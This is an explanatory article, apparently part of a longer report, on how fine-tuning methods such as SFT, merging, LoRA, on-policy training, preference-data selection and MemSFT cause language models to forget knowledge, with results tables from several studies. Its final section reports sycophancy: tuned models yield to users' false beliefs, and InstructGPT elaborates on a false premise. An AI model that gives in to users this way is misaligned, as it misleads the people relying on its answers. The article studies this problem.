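The idea is that all four copies learn to follow instructions, but each also picks up different quirks from its own data, and averaging the copies weakens those quirks. The last column shows scores on MT-bench, which rates replies in conversation.

| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | TruthfulQA | School maths | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
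| Base model | 45.96 | 24.85 | 13.57 | Not given |
| Ordinary SFT | 49.74 | 25.83 | 18.50 | 4.86 |
| SFT with replay | 49.46 | 26.32 | 18.27 | 4.78 |
| Split and merged | 50.43 | 29.13 | 20.62 | 5.19 |

The merged model did best on all four tests and took almost no extra compute to train, since each copy trained on only a quarter of the data. Merging seems to work like a vote. When only one of the four copies got an MMLU question wrong, the merged model usually got it right.

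Llama 2 had not scored below its base model after SFT, so the results for Baichuan 2 7B are more relevant to an alignment tax. Its MMLU score was 54.33 before tuning, 52.18 after ordinary SFT and 53.92 after splitting and merging, so merging avoided about four fifths of the loss, at least on a multiple-choice exam. Merging also needs enough data to split. With LIMA's 1,000 examples, merging lowered the MMLU score slightly, from 46.70 to 46.25.

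### When merging and LoRA fall short

Harmon and colleagues had much less success with merging. They averaged each of three 7-billion-weight models, one for coding and two for reasoning, with the model it had started from. Mixing in even a little of the starting model made Qwen 2.5 Coder's results worse and OpenThinker3's much worse. The other reasoning model, OpenThinker, improved slightly overall but got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly before merging.

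Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons. They merged only two models at a time, while earlier studies often merged eight or more. Their models' weights may also have moved unusually far apart, and averaging two distant sets of weights may not produce a good model of any kind. The second reason would also explain why Fu and colleagues did better, since their four copies were all trained fairly lightly from the same starting point.

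In CapTrack, Thede and colleagues merged assistants tuned on legal data with the original assistants. Merging reduced forgetting, but giving the tuned model less weight reduced legal performance along with forgetting. In a separate experiment, lowering the rank of LoRA, which is the width of its added matrices, had the same effect. Replacing the legal training data with general instructions didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

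Thede and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch trade-off". Their forgetting score covers far more than facts. The trade-off may also be harsher for legal training than for conversational training, because learning a new field probably requires larger changes to a model's weights than learning mainly a new style.

LoRA has a mixed record as a remedy. The medical tuning that sharply lowered a Llama model's TriviaQA score used LoRA, although most of the errors came from the form of the answers. Dou and colleagues designed LoRAMoE, which divides the new learning among several LoRA modules, to protect world knowledge. When Fu and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B, it was less helpful than ordinary SFT, scoring 3.67 on MT-bench compared with 4.86, and its MMLU score was also lower.

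### Training on the model's own replies

SFT trains a model to reproduce replies that someone else wrote, even if the model was very unlikely to write them. In on-policy training, the model writes the replies itself, and training makes the good ones more likely. The model almost never writes replies that it gives a tiny probability, so training rarely pushes it towards them.

On-policy training can therefore change a model less. Suppose a model $\pi_0$ gives a good reply with probability $p$. Discard its bad replies and train it to give the good ones in their original proportions, and call the resulting distribution $P^*$. Then for any distribution $Q$ that contains only good replies,

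$$D_{KL}(Q \parallel \pi_0) = \log\frac{1}{p} + D_{KL}(Q \parallel P^*)$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ is $P^*$. Of all the ways to make every reply good, $P^*$ is therefore the closest to the original model. The table gives an invented example in which a reply is good if it names Quill.

| Reply | Original model | Trained on its own good replies | SFT on the third reply |
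|---|---|---|---|
| "Marta Quill designed it." | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "It was Marta Quill's work." | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 |
| "Great question! Marta Quill designed it." | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Replies that don't name Quill | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

Both kinds of training make the model name Quill every time, but SFT changes the model much more. On-policy training has this advantage mainly when the developer accepts several styles. If the developer insists on the cheerful opening, only the third reply qualifies, and both methods produce the same result.

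Two studies from 2025 support the general idea. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT when both did similarly well on the new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on that task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning and attributed this to training on the model's own replies.

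*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) still trains on replies that other people wrote, but adds a safeguard from PPO. It compares each token's current probability with its probability at the start of a round of updates. Once the ratio passes a set limit, such as 1.2, the token stops contributing to the update. This prevents sudden changes, although smaller changes could still add up over many rounds.

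Training a model on its own replies doesn't guarantee low forgetting. PPO is on-policy, but InstructGPT's scores kept falling during PPO training despite a KL penalty. In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues had the model write several replies to each prompt, then trained it on the one with the highest reward. They found a pronounced tax, even though this procedure is close to the one in the table.

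Comparisons of training methods also give mixed results. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after SFT and reinforcement learning in reasoning models, though these models differed in many other ways. Thede and colleagues tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt. On average, GRPO caused about as little forgetting as DPO, which caused much less than SFT. But some models became noticeably worse at following instructions.

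The most relevant recall scores come from the Olmo 3 models, which all lost points on PopQA during reinforcement learning. More SFT might have lowered their scores further, but there was no matching SFT run to compare. Even so, a small change on maths prompts evidently doesn't guarantee a small change on questions about obscure people.

Another limit of on-policy training is that it can only strengthen replies the model sometimes gives. A model that never names Quill is never rewarded for doing so. The developer therefore can't teach new facts this way, but also avoids much of the harm of training on facts the model doesn't know.

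### Choosing which preferences to train on

A developer who uses DPO can also leave out the examples most likely to cause damage. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, published in August, rate each pair of replies on three kinds of risk. The first is the margin between the preferred reply $y_w$ and the rejected reply $y_l$ under the starting model $\pi_0$:

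$$\Delta p = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_0(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_0(y_l\mid x)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y|$, keeps long replies from looking improbable just because they are long. Margins near zero are the safest. If the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the right reply, and training on the pair teaches it little. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong preference, which takes a bigger change to the weights.

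The second risk is a large difference in length, because the model may learn about length instead of quality. The third is vocabulary similar to that of general training data, which Kim and colleagues expected to make the preferences harder to learn.

For each kind of risk, they sorted the pairs into groups by level of risk and trained a model on one group at a time. The table compares the lowest-risk group with the fourth-lowest. Preference accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the model gives the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one.

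| Pairs sorted by | General ability lost, lowest → fourth | Preference accuracy gained, lowest → fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.08 → 0.84 | 3.33 → 3.33 |
| Difference in length | 0.38 → 1.35 | 3.20 → 3.20 |
| Similar vocabulary | 0.95 → 0.84 | 3.80 → 2.61 |

For margin and length, the riskier group of examples reduced general ability more and brought no extra gain. So at least part of the tax seems to come from examples the developer could leave out. But the differences are about a point or less, so some of the pattern may be chance.

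Their full method, BALIGN, combines the three risks into one score and discards the riskiest pairs. Kim and colleagues report that it protected general abilities without reducing the alignment gains. They measured general ability as an average over knowledge, reasoning, coding, maths and instruction following, so the result doesn't show the effect on factual recall separately. Preference accuracy also doesn't show whether people find the assistant more helpful.

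### Storing new learning in a separate model

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, a method from July, leave the assistant's weights alone and put the new learning in a second model, which they call a memory. Both models predict each token, and a small network called a router decides how much the memory counts:

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{assistant}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{memory}}$$

Suppose the assistant gives "Marta" a probability of 0.9 and the memory gives it 0.1. If the router sets $\lambda$ to 0.05, the combined probability is 0.86, and the assistant will usually name Quill. If it wrongly sets $\lambda$ to 0.6, the probability falls to 0.42. The fact can't disappear from the assistant's weights, but a bad routing decision can still make the assistant less likely to state it.

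To train the memory, Wang and colleagues search the specialist data for passages similar to the current one and note which tokens follow them. The memory learns to predict that mixture of tokens as well as the actual next token. They then train the router on specialist and general examples, with a loss term that pushes $\lambda$ up on the specialist examples and down on the general ones.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on 500,000 biology examples, many of them about DNA or protein sequences. MATH-500 is a maths test, and C-Eval is a multiple-choice exam in Chinese.

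| Qwen3-8B | Biology tasks | MATH-500 | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 5.07 | 95.5 | 79.3 |
| SFT | 37.34 | 85.2 | 77.0 |
| LoRA | 32.07 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| MemSFT | 42.84 | 96.4 | 79.2 |

MemSFT learned the most biology, and its scores on the two general tests barely fell. SFT lowered the average of five general tests from 80.56 to 67.04, and LoRA lowered it to 63.48. More than half of SFT's drop came from a test of instruction following, so most of the drop wasn't a loss of knowledge. But SFT also lowered the score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, from 88.0 to 74.9.

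Much of the extra computation in MemSFT happens when people use the assistant. Its memory has 8 billion weights and runs at every token, which roughly doubles the computation for an assistant of the same size. Training takes less computation because one memory can serve several assistants that share a tokenizer. Adapting four Qwen3 models this way took 22% of the computation that SFT would have needed.

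This is the clearest evidence here that a model can gain a new skill without losing old ones. However, Wang and colleagues tested specialist fields rather than conversational style, and their general tests didn't include closed-book recall. Style is harder to confine to a separate model because it affects nearly every reply. In principle, a router could take the friendly opening from the memory and the lighthouse designer's name from a base model. This is worth trying because tuned and base models differ most at the start of a reply.

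### What search can and can't fix

A developer can also accept some loss and let the assistant look facts up. Harmon and colleagues list retrieval, or fetching documents, among the promising responses to forgetting. A good article about Port Ellery can supply Quill's name whether the model has lost it entirely or it is only hard to reach. The assistant still has to detect that it needs to look the name up, and a model that confidently answers "Tom Ferrand" may not search.

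Search can make up for lost facts only if the model can still properly understand the articles it finds, and tuning can harm that ability too. For example, PPO without replay made InstructGPT much worse at answering questions about a supplied passage.

Search is a poor remedy for sycophancy because a sycophantic model often isn't missing a fact. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained lost extra accuracy when a user stated a false belief, so they must sometimes have had the right answer available. InstructGPT had a related problem with false premises. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before adding that no scientific evidence supported them. The researchers blamed the scarcity of false premises in the training prompts and expected that adding such prompts would greatly reduce the problem. Similarly,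 an assistant that has found Quill's name in an article must still have learned to tell a user who insists on Ferrand that the article names Quill.
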